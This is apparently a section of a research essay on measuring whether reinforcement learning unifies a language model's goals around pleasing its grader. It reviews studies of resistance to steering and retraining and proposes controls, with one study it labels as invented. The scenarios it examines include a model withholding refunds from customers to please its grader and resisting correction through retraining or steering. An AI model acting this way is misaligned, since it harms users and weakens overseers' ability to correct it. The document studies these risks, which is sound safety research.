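Steering seems to have less effect on larger models, but the reason may be unrelated to goals. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights towards or away from refusing harmful requests, and found a weaker effect in the larger models. They suspect that the added direction has less influence in larger models because more computation follows it.

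They summarise the decline with the curve

*y* = 0.081 + 2.4*e*^(−0.42*x*),

where *y* is the peak effect and *x* is the model's size in billions of weights. This gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so nearly all the decline comes between 7B and 13B. A curve with three adjustable numbers can also fit almost any three declining points, which makes it a poor basis for predicting larger models.

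Steering models away from refusal worked better than steering them towards it. Ali and colleagues think this is because safety training had already brought the models close to maximum refusal, leaving little room to increase it. Researchers could easily mistake such a ceiling effect for resistance to steering.

Features also differ in how easily they steer a model. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) compared 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures, and found large differences between types. As steering strength increased, trait expression first rose and then fell. Researchers who steer a goal-related feature and an unrelated one at the same strength may therefore be comparing points on opposite sides of the peak.

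### Recovery while steering continues

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues' *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can recover from steering. They use "endogenous steering resistance" to mean a model's recovery from irrelevant steering while the steering continues. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

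The main experiment used 38 requests for explanations and thousands of steered answers from each of five models. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model then divided each answer into attempts and scored each one, counting a new attempt only when the answer explicitly started again. An answer counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

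Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8 per cent of answers, while Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models each did so in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, none of the models started again in any of 7,892 answers. McKenzie and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. They also steered Llama-3.3-70B earlier, about 41 per cent of the way through its layers compared with 48 to 62 per cent in the others, which left it more layers in which to correct the steering. They chose that layer because it gave better results.

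The researchers also identified 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers that did not. Ablating all 26 in Llama-3.3-70B reduced the share of answers with a renewed attempt by about a quarter, from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent. Ablating random features with similar frequency and strength did not reduce this share. The 26 features therefore contribute to the behaviour, but they don't form a simple detector of irrelevant text, since about half were more active when the answer was relevant.

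Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised the rate of renewed attempts from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, but the share of attempts that succeeded hardly changed. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on written examples of self-correction also led to more attempts but no better success rate. It is therefore easy to make a model try again more often without making it better at recovering.

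### How much of the recovery comes from the text

A model may start again simply because it reads its own irrelevant sentences. To test this, the researchers took the beginnings of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. The model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of these continuations, compared with 2 to 3 per cent of a matched set of steered answers. About 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The visible text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, without the model detecting interference in its activations.

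The text explains less of what happens after the correction. Using 447 episodes, the researchers compared how relevant the steered model's writing was in three situations:

| What the steered model wrote | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| An answer from scratch | 8.7 |
| A continuation of relevant text supplied by the researchers | 30.4 |
| Its own text after correcting itself | 54.5 |

Relevant text raised the score by about 22 points, roughly half the gain that followed a natural correction. The other half could come from the particular wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms that keep the answer on topic. Selection may also explain some of it, because the study's definition counts an episode as resistance only if the later attempt was better than the first.

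These results are weak evidence about unification. Returning to the question serves the user and would usually score well with a grader, so the experiment can't show which objective, if any, the model was protecting. Counting explicit restarts would also be misleading across RL checkpoints, because RL made Olmo 3 write "wait" far more often, and the same judge might report growing resistance when only the model's wording had changed. A better measure would score how relevant the answer becomes over time, whether or not the model says it is correcting itself. The judge would need careful testing, since McKenzie and colleagues tried one that also counted silent recoveries, and it scored gradual improvement where a human rater saw little.

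### Retraining and elasticity

Resistance to retraining concerns changes to the weights. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "elasticity" for a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound means that the further a model has moved from that behaviour, the faster it returns when trained in the opposite direction.

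In one test of resistance, researchers fine-tuned a model and saved it at three points. They trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training loss was lower for the later versions trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, although in one case the losses were almost equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). The two directions used different answers as targets, so part of the gap may exist only because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

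Researchers tested rebound by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models that had seen more examples in the first stage lost the trained behaviour faster in the second. The behaviour also declined faster at first in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

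Ji and colleagues explain this by the amount of data behind each behaviour. In their theory, a small disturbance changes the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as fine-tuning, further training would damage the fit to the fine-tuning data about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. They say they have not tested elasticity systematically through pretraining and alignment, and they leave its exact relation to model size to future work. Larger models may also learn more from each new example, which would make them lose the old behaviour faster even without any pull towards pretraining.

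Elasticity also differs from the resistance that unification predicts, because it preserves what the model learned in pretraining rather than what it learned later. If elasticity does grow with model size, an objective learned during RL should be *easier* to remove from a larger model, unless RL changed the model much more deeply than this fine-tuning did.

### Later tests of rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, confirmed that rebound occurs and found it in both directions. Training on harmful data quickly made safe models unsafe, and training on harmless data quickly restored models that had misbehaved after training on bad examples. Ji and colleagues had found that reversal was faster after more training, but these models returned rapidly to their starting level however long the first stage had lasted. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison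 between model sizes.

Huang and colleagues trace part of the effect to how narrow the trained answers are. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull at one token is

rebound = −*p* Σ*a*ᵢ² + (1 − *p*) Σ*b*ᵢ².

Here *p* is the probability that the answer will turn out safe, *a*ᵢ are the probabilities of each next token among safe answers, and *b*ᵢ are the same probabilities among unsafe ones. A negative rebound means the model moves towards unsafe answers. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. If every safe answer continues with the same token, the rebound is −0.89. If safe answers are also spread over ten tokens, it is −0.08.

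The experiments matched this prediction. Models trained on safe answers from one fixed template became unsafe faster than models trained on varied ones, even when the later training data had nothing to do with safety. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning, but if something similar holds for RL, a model whose answers become narrower could become easier to retrain even if its goals haven't changed.

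Reversing a behaviour need not erase it. The researchers trained a behaviour into models, trained it out, and then trained it in again. The models had similar scores before the third stage, but those with longer original training relearned the behaviour faster. A pull towards pretraining can't explain this, because it gives no reason for equally reversed models to relearn at different speeds. Researchers who train a model to stop pleasing its grader should therefore also measure how quickly it relearns the behaviour, and compare that with how quickly a model that never had the behaviour learns it.

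Activation patching can test how deeply training has installed a behaviour, and it requires no retraining. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that replacing a fine-tuned model's activations at a middle layer with those of its earlier version can restore the earlier behaviour, even though the fine-tuned later layers still produce the answer. Researchers could use Olmo 3's public checkpoints to patch in pre-RL activations one layer at a time and see where the model stops favouring its grader.

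### Comparing features at equal strength

Rising resistance is evidence of unification only if resistance rises more against disturbances that threaten the candidate goal than against equally strong ones that don't. Otherwise, greater general capability could explain the rise. Gupta and colleagues matched the damage done to different models, and McKenzie and colleagues matched their random features for frequency and strength. Nobody appears to have combined this kind of matching with a test of goals across RL checkpoints.

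The ideal comparison would use the same feature in both conditions, which would rule out differences in frequency, size or location. Researchers could use the synthetic documents from the o3 experiment to teach one copy of each checkpoint that its grader rewards list comprehensions, and another copy that its grader ignores list style and rewards clear variable names. They would then steer both copies towards writing loops during a long coding task. Writing loops would lower the first copy's marks but not the second's.

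Resistance could then be

*R* = 1 − (effect late in the task / effect at the start).

If steering lowers the share of comprehensions by 60 points at the start and by 24 points at the end, *R* is 0.6. The results might develop in either of these ways:

| Checkpoint | *R* when the grader cares | *R* when the grader doesn't care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Late, possibility A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
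| Late, possibility B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the model's goals have unified around pleasing the grader, the test should show possibility A, and the same difference should appear in refunds and research summaries when a suitable feature is used for each. In possibility B, the model has become better at recovering from any disturbance. Researchers should repeat the test with loops and comprehensions swapped, in case the model returns to one style more easily than the other.

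Researchers need to recalibrate the strength of the push at every checkpoint, because activations can grow and choices can become less random during training. They could choose the strength that produces the same initial effect in both copies. But a model that resists from the first line would then receive a stronger push, and *R* would not include that resistance. The study should therefore also report the strength required.

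The same comparison works for the other interventions. For ablation, researchers would remove equal direct effects from two habits, only one of which serves the candidate goal, and then let the agent finish its task. For retraining, they would choose two equally common and equally varied behaviours, train against each with the same kind of data, and count the examples needed to halve its frequency. If the number needed for the behaviour that serves the candidate goal keeps rising relative to the other as RL proceeds, that would be evidence for unification.

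If earlier ablations have found a component that seems to represent the objective, researchers should test it separately from the habits, because changing that component should easily redirect a cleanly unified model.

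## Ruling out capability growth and entropy collapse

A model can become more consistent, harder to push off course and apparently more localized while its goals stay the same. RL usually makes a model more capable and less random, and either change can produce much of what unification predicts. Researchers therefore need to know how much of a trend each change would produce by itself.

### How a better model can look more unified

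Suppose a model chooses between two options, one of which its grader would score higher. When the model works out which one that is, it picks that option 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it picks at random. An early checkpoint works this out in half its attempts, so it picks the higher-scoring option 70 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5). A later checkpoint works it out in 95 per cent of attempts, so it picks that option 88 per cent of the time. The later checkpoint looks more strongly inclined to follow its grader in every kind of task, although it has only become better at working out which option the grader would score higher.

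Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate a model's ability from its tendency to use that ability. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score).

The random score is what an agent would get by acting at random, and the predicted score is what the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model does no better than chance.

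In one task, a model had three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to stack two of them into the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. To predict the score, the researchers separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

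With five blocks, a random pair has an average height of 15 centimetres. If a model's estimates predict a tower of 17 centimetres and the model builds one of 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5. If a later checkpoint estimates heights better, the predicted height might rise to 17.4 and the actual height to 16.2. Goal-directedness is still 0.5, because the model uses the same share of a greater ability.

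Everitt and colleagues tested eight models available in early 2025. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower, so it scored lower on goal-directedness. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, so the measure seems to capture something fairly general. However, all the tasks involved blocks, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies.

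The experiments covered only goals stated in the prompt. Researchers could apply the formula to a candidate goal, such as pleasing the grader, by testing whether each checkpoint can identify the option the grader prefers and carry it out when told to. In the example with two options, a model that always used its understanding would pick the grader's option 75 per cent of the time at the early checkpoint and 97.5 per cent at the late one. Goal-directedness is then 0.20/0.25 = 0.8 at the early checkpoint and 0.38/0.475 = 0.8 at the late one, so the correction removes the whole apparent rise.

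The early figure is less reliable, because a 5-point error in the observed rate changes it by 0.2 and the late figure by about 0.1. The correction also depends on what counts as an ability. If ability means stating the grader's preference when asked, the formula would count the more frequent recall at later o3 checkpoints as greater goal-directedness, though better memory could also explain it.

### Easy tasks and matched checkpoints

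Researchers can also use tasks so easy that ability hardly matters. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) uses such tasks to measure propensities, or systematic tendencies such as avoiding risk or answering without knowing the answer. It has about 250 simple questions for each propensity, each with three options. Two options match opposite biases, and the third would not attract a model strongly biased in either direction.

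They place each model at a point θ on a scale and give each question a band of acceptable values. Apart from a scaling factor, the probability of a correct answer is

σ(*a*(θ − lower limit)) × σ(*a*(upper limit − θ)),

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how sharp the limits are. For example, a model that likes red has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to produce the wrong answer. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference will. Questions with different bands therefore measure how strong a tendency is.

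A study of goals could vary the stakes in the same way, by changing how much money the customer in the refund task loses when the model responds politely instead of issuing the refund. If every checkpoint can easily process the refund, but later checkpoints withhold it at larger losses to the customer in order to please the grader, greater ability is unlikely to explain the change.

There is modest evidence that propensities help to predict behaviour. Adding propensities to measures of ability raised the AUROC for predicting correct answers by an average of 0.019 on benchmarks left out of the fitting. On new questions from benchmarks used in the fitting, the gain was 0.0015, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

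Easy questions may also fail to bring out a goal that appears mainly in long agentic tasks. For those tasks, researchers can measure how often each checkpoint succeeds when told which outcome to produce, then keep only the tasks on which every checkpoint succeeds at least, say, 95 per cent of the time. They should choose the tasks using one set of attempts and test goals using another, because a weak checkpoint will pass some tasks by luck. Matching checkpoints on a benchmark's overall score is not enough, since two checkpoints can have the same score but succeed on different tasks.

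Checkpoints matched on success can still differ in how random their outputs are. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They used a program to list every valid solution, then calculated the share that the model found in 320 attempts. On 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, this share fell from 56 to 29 per cent. The match was loose, because the early checkpoint solved many of these problems in only a few of its attempts, but the model had clearly become more likely to repeat the same solutions.

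### Policy entropy and its collapse

Policy entropy measures the randomness of a model's choices. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

*H* is 0.67 for two options with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, 0.20 for probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and 0 if one option is certain. Researchers usually calculate *H* for each next token and average it over whole answers and many prompts.

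Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, followed entropy while training 11 base models on maths and code, without any measure to keep entropy up. It fell sharply at first and then declined towards zero. On average, 73 per cent of the fall and 76 per cent of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They found that accuracy *R* on test problems closely followed

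*R* = −*a* exp(*H*) + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.7, for example, a fall in entropy from 0.6 to 0.1 would raise accuracy from 34 to 48 per cent. Accuracy could never exceed 50 per cent, its value when entropy reaches zero. Using only the first 36 steps of training, Cui and colleagues could predict the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

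Entropy falls because RL raises the probability of well-rewarded actions, most of which the model already favours. If a rare action earns a high reward, entropy rises. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same pattern for several algorithms and shows that software details matter too. For example, rounding the model's outputs to 16 bits biases training towards lower entropy. Two runs with the same tasks and rewards could therefore differ in consistency because of a rounding setting.

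Agents can lose entropy too. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. But *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports that entropy rose sharply in unstable runs when reward collapsed.

Later work also shows that the curve Cui and colleagues found does not hold generally, as they suspected. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an adjustable bonus for randomness to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on competition maths still rose. Across their runs, the correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following test. Researchers therefore can't assume that a correction for capability also corrects for entropy.

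Average entropy per token can also be misleading, because much of it reflects wording. A model might settle on one way of writing an apology while still varying in whether it pays the refund. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds that average entropy doesn't track reasoning performance, and argues that what matters is how a model's uncertainty is distributed over right and wrong answers and over different kinds of solution. A study of goals should measure the entropy of the outcomes a model chooses.

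### Sharpening and agreement between contexts

Suppose a model chooses between A, which pleases the grader, and B, which follows the developer's rules. If it picks A with probability *p* in one context and *q* in another, the chance that two draws agree is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½).

If a model chooses A over B with probability 0.6 in every context, two draws from different contexts agree 52 per cent of the time. If RL sharpens that preference to 0.95, they agree 90.5 per cent of the time, although the model favoured A in every context from the start. But if one context favours A and the other favours B, the same sharpening reduces agreement from 48 to 9.5 per cent.

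| What the contexts favour | Agreement at 0.6 | Agreement at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour A | 52% | 90.5% |
| One favours A, one favours B | 48% | 9.5% |
| Eight of ten favour A, two favour B (average over all pairs) | 51% | 62% |

Sharpening strengthens whatever pattern already exists. In the last row, average agreement rises by 11 points even though the model still favours B in two contexts, and more strongly than before. Anyone who tracked only the average could mistake this for unification. Unification requires the favoured options to converge, which here means the model must come to favour A in those two contexts as well.

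Sharpening that raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.95 multiplies the log-odds of A by about 7.3, from 0.41 to 2.94. Where the model favours B, the log-odds of A are negative, and multiplying them by a positive number keeps them negative, so sharpening can't explain a change of sign. Capability growth still could, if the model had misidentified what the grader rewards in those contexts, so researchers should apply the capability correction as well.

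Too few samples can create false convergence. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the model chooses A with probability 0.6 in all ten contexts, and researchers take 20 draws from each. B will be the majority choice in about 13 per cent of contexts by chance, so at least one context will typically seem to dissent. If the probability of A rises to 0.95 at a later checkpoint, this almost never happens, and the contexts will seem to have converged even though they all favoured A from the start. With 100 draws per context at the early checkpoint, B would be the majority choice less than 2 per cent of the time. Early checkpoints therefore need more draws than late ones.

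Other measures also need controls for randomness and accuracy. Less random answers produce fewer cycles in utility fits, and a less random model is harder to steer. Error-incoherence depends on accuracy.

### Lowering an early checkpoint's temperature

Researchers can sharpen an early checkpoint without training it by lowering its sampling temperature *T*. A model gives each possible token a score *z*ᵢ, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). If a single token decides the choice, lowering *T* from 1 to about 0.14 raises a preference of 0.6 to 0.95.

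Researchers would find the temperature at which the early checkpoint's choices have the same average entropy as the late checkpoint's, then repeat the consistency test with the early checkpoint at that temperature. If both checkpoints average 62 per cent agreement, sharpening alone could explain the rise. If the early checkpoint averages 62 per cent and the late one 90, something else has changed.

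This control works less well when a choice takes many tokens, because lowering the temperature can change which outcome a model chooses most often. Suppose an answer can begin in three ways. Two lead to A, with probability 0.3 each, and the third leads to B, with probability 0.4. At normal temperature the model chooses A 60 per cent of the time. At *T* = 0.14 it chooses B about 80 per cent of the time, because the most likely opening leads to B.

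Researchers can avoid this problem by sharpening the measured choice probabilities instead of the sampling. They would estimate the probability of each outcome in each context, multiply all the log-odds by one factor, chosen so that the entropy matches the late checkpoint's, and calculate the expected agreement. Using one factor assumes that training sharpens choices equally in every context, so they should repeat the calculation with a separate factor for each context.

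RL does not sharpen every part of an answer equally either, so a single temperature can't reproduce its effect. Zhou and Li gave early and late checkpoints the same valid solutions and measured how likely each checkpoint was to write them. Over training, the log-likelihood fell by 4.50 nats per token before the first arithmetic operation, but by only 0.28 afterwards. The late checkpoint could often still finish solutions that it no longer started. Given only the first number and operation, it completed a solution of that kind 21.2 per cent of the time, up from 1.8 per cent without them.

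Raising the late checkpoint's temperature doesn't reverse the change well. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the share of solutions found from 11.1 to only 12.7 per cent, and lowered accuracy from 27.8 to 26.4 per cent. Mixing the weights of some late layers with those from step 50 increased the share to 15.2 per cent without lowering accuracy.

A stronger control is a second training run that keeps entropy high. Jin and colleagues report two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same average accuracy on maths (45.0 and 45.4 per cent) but entropies of 0.018 and 0.309. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an RL training library, describes a method from Cui and colleagues that kept entropy more than ten times higher than standard training and also improved average accuracy. If favoured options converged in both the low-entropy and high-entropy runs, entropy collapse could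 not be the main cause of the convergence. Nobody appears to have tested such a pair for consistent goals, and the method that preserves entropy could affect what the model learns in other ways.

This problem may be smaller in Olmo 3 7B. Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation in its maths answers at 1.19 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.27 after direct preference optimization and 1.14 after RL. Accuracy rose from 45 to 61 per cent over the same stages. In another 7B model, trained with RL directly from its base version, entropy fell from 1.06 to 0.74. These figures cover only the first step of maths problems, so a study of Olmo 3 would still need to measure the entropy of its choices in other tasks.

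### Templates that ignore the context

A model can also become consistent by paying less attention to the task in front of it. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. They trained agents on puzzles, maths, web shopping and other tasks, and found that the agents' reasoning could remain varied within each task while becoming much the same across tasks of a kind. They separate the two with

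*H*(*Z*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*),

where *X* is the input and *Z* the reasoning. *H*(*Z*|*X*) is the variety of reasoning for one input, which is what policy entropy measures. *I*(*X*;*Z*), the mutual information, is how much the reasoning reveals about which input produced it. In template collapse, mutual information falls while entropy stays high, so matching temperatures would not detect it.

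To estimate mutual information, the researchers calculate how probable each piece of reasoning would be under every prompt in a batch, then count how often the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, this would happen 1.6 per cent of the time by chance. The measure fell before the agents' performance did. Across runs, its best version had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while the correlation for entropy was slightly negative.

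Template collapse would produce a false positive in a simple test of whether favoured options converge. An agent that apologises and closes every case will seem to have one objective if the grader always prefers an apology. Researchers should therefore define action A by its result rather than its wording, and reverse the grader's preference in half the contexts. An agent that aims to satisfy the grader will then switch to the other action, while one that follows a template will keep apologising.

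### Consistency that developers train in directly

Developers increasingly train models to be consistent. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) cites five studies that train models to behave the same way across prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. It also describes character training, which gives a model a stable set of traits, and methods that keep a model close to its usual persona. All of these could raise cross-context consistency without ordinary RL.

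For example, a developer might train a model to review code the same way whether or not the user claims to have written it. Reviews would become more consistent, but the model would only have learned to ignore one kind of remark. Researchers could test whether the consistency extends to refunds and research summaries, where the training included no such examples. They could also make the remark relevant by telling the model that its grader wrote the code and dislikes criticism. A model that aims to please its grader should then soften its review, while one that has learned to ignore such remarks should not.

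Consistency that was trained directly can still reflect genuine goal unification, since a model trained to keep one character everywhere might acquire an objective shared across contexts. The timing of the increase would show which training stage produced it. If consistency jumps during character training and stays level during agentic RL, the result is not evidence that agentic RL unifies goals. A second run without the consistency data would be more conclusive.

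Tests should also include long sessions. Jhaveri and colleagues cite several studies in which models' personas drifted over long conversations and agentic tasks, so a model that looks consistent in short prompts may be less consistent after a hundred actions.

### Training data and tasks that become more uniform

RL on a narrower range of tasks can have a similar effect. Jin and colleagues trained models on equally large subsets of a maths dataset that differed in variety. Training on the less varied subsets usually produced lower entropy. A model trained on one such subset of 616 problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000, so one could not tell from good test scores that the training data had been narrow.

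Graders can become more uniform too. Early in a run, unit tests might score code while people score refunds. If the developer later replaces both with one language model following one set of instructions, separate habits for code and refunds may start to produce similar choices. The mix of tasks can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. Cui and colleagues, for instance, removed prompts on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. Under such a rule, an improving model stops training on tasks it has mastered and starts training on ones that used to be too hard.

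Researchers should record which tasks and graders were used in training before each checkpoint. If consistency rises just after the training mix narrows, and only on tasks like those that remain, the model has probably learned a habit that covers most of its current training. If its goals have unified, its choices should also become more consistent on kinds of tasks that RL never used. Researchers should apply the sharpening controls to those tasks too, because Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell even on prompts outside the training domain, though by less than on prompts within it.

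## Reading the measurements together

Even after these corrections, a study's measures may disagree. For example, a model's choices could become more consistent across tasks while the components that produce them stay spread through the network.

Treating every rising measure as separate evidence would exaggerate the case for unification. Suppose each of three measures is three times as likely to rise in a model that is unifying as in one that isn't. If the measures were independent, three rises together would favour unification by 27 to 1. But if falling entropy drives all three, the second and third rises add almost no evidence, and the ratio stays close to 3 to 1. Researchers should therefore apply the controls to each measure before looking at the overall pattern.

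### Which explanation each pattern favours

In this table, localization means that different tasks depend on the same few components, and a rise "survives" if it remains after controlling for both capability and entropy.

| Localization | Consistency | Resistance | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises and survives | Rises and survives | Rises most when the goal is at stake, and survives | Unified objective |
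| Rises within single tasks, if at all | Rises, but the entropy control removes the rise | Rises equally for all disturbances, and the entropy control removes the rise | Sharpened patchwork |
| Rises only in components that instructed tasks also need | Rises, but the capability control removes the rise | Rises equally for all disturbances, and the capability control removes the rise | General capability growth |
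| Survives within groups of tasks but not between them | Survives within groups but not between them | Survives, but protects a different goal in each group | Several competing objectives |
| Stays level | Rises and survives | Rises most when the goal is at stake, and survives | Unified but distributed objective |

Consistency matters most, because a model whose choices serve different ends in different tasks isn't unified, even if its components are compact. Localization matters least, since an objective can be spread through the network.

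The last row is the easiest to misuse, because separate habits shaped by the same grader can also produce consistent choices without shared components. To conclude that a model has a distributed objective, researchers would need the result on resistance and consistent choices in tasks that the grader never scored.

Real results will often not match any one row exactly. If resistance is the only effect that survives, a badly matched control is probably a better explanation than any of the five in the rows.

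### An invented study

The following study is invented, with noise-free numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Researchers train a small and a large model with the same RL recipe and test an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each. The tests cover ten kinds of task in which the model can either please its grader or follow the developer's rules.

Agreement is the chance that two choices from different kinds of task favour the same side. Sharing is the participation ratio within single tasks divided by the participation ratio for effects averaged over all tasks. It is 1 if every task depends on the same components, and 0.1 if ten tasks depend on ten separate sets of equal size. Resistance is the share of a steering effect that has disappeared by the end of a task.

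| Measure | Small model (early, middle, late) | Large model (early, middle, late) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 53%, 65%, 77% | 49%, 55%, 73% |
| Agreement beyond sharpening, on tasks that every checkpoint understands | 0, 0, 0 points | 0, 0, 20 points |
| Sharing | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Sharing without ability components | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Resistance | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 |
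| Extra resistance when the grader cares | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.2 |

Without the controls, the two models look similar. Agreement rises by 24 points in each, and sharing and resistance also rise. From these increases alone, a reader would naturally conclude that RL gradually unified both models.

The entropy control changes the result for the small model. At every checkpoint, the model favours the grader in nine of the ten kinds of task and the rules in the other. Only the strength of these preferences changes, from 65 to 85 to 97 per cent. Sharpening the early checkpoint's preferences to 97 per cent gives 77 per cent agreement, the same as at the late checkpoint.

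The large model favours the grader in six kinds of task at first, then in eight, and finally in all ten, while the strength of its preferences rises only from 75 to 80 to 84 per cent. Sharpening its early preferences to 84 per cent would leave agreement at 48 per cent, so sharpening can't explain the rise to 73 per cent.

The capability control changes when the rise in agreement appears to happen. When the researchers ask the early large model what the grader rewards, it answers wrongly for two kinds of task. By the middle checkpoint it answers correctly, and its choices on those same two kinds of task have switched to the ones the grader rewards. With those tasks excluded, the large model's agreement is 52, 53 and 73 per cent at the early, middle and late checkpoints, while sharpening alone predicts 52, 53 and 53. All of the change that sharpening doesn't explain therefore happens between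 the middle and late checkpoints.

The other measures point to the same conclusion. In the small model, the rise in sharing comes entirely from components whose ablation also harms instructed tasks, and the model resists steering just as well when the outcome doesn't affect its grade. The small model is a sharpened patchwork, and the large one fits the row for a unified objective. The small model could still be dangerous, since it does what its grader rewards in nine out of ten kinds of task.

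One run of the large model is weak evidence for a claim about RL in general. If two more runs gave 17 and 4 points of agreement beyond sharpening, the average of the three would be 14, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 35.

Controls have similarly overturned results in actual studies. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models that had learned harmful behaviour from narrow fine-tuning at first seemed to lose it after training on only a few good examples. Response lengths in the training data largely explained this. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

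### Models with a known structure

Controls for capability and entropy can't show that a metric detects unification, so researchers also need models whose structure they already know, like the pair proposed for checking crosscoder counts. They need a positive control trained to have one broad objective, and a negative control trained on separate habits that produce the same behaviour in training.

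Researchers should drop any metric that doesn't separate the positive controls from the negative ones, because changes in it during RL would not be evidence for or against unification. With five controls of each kind, a metric that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of placing all the positive controls above all the negative ones.

Højmark and colleagues replaced an early measure of reward-seeking with the grader gap because the early measure did not distinguish between authorities. They tested it on three positive controls. To make each control, they told a model to act for one authority, kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to present pleasing that authority as its own aim, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They then gave each control a belief about one authority at a time, and its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority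 they chose.

Their controls had no matching patchworks. The closest published pair comes from a much simpler setting. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network turns a pixel's coordinates into a colour, so the researchers can display what each neuron computes as a picture.

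One network came from Picbreeder, a website where users evolved pictures, and the other learned to reproduce the finished image through gradient descent. The evolved network comes close to computing each regularity once and reusing it. The other has several disconnected pieces that do the same job, which Kumar and colleagues compare to copied and pasted code. A metric for shared structure should distinguish the two networks, but they also differ in how they were produced, and neither has a goal. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a term to the training loss that should encourage unified representations, which could let researchers train both networks in a pair in nearly the same way.

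In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide a larger set of models that behave alike in training. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. The models could fit the training strings equally well by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking whether they nest properly. Every model reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On strings where the two rules disagree, most models followed one rule or the other. A small group instead judged each string by its first symbol, which they didn't do on familiar strings.

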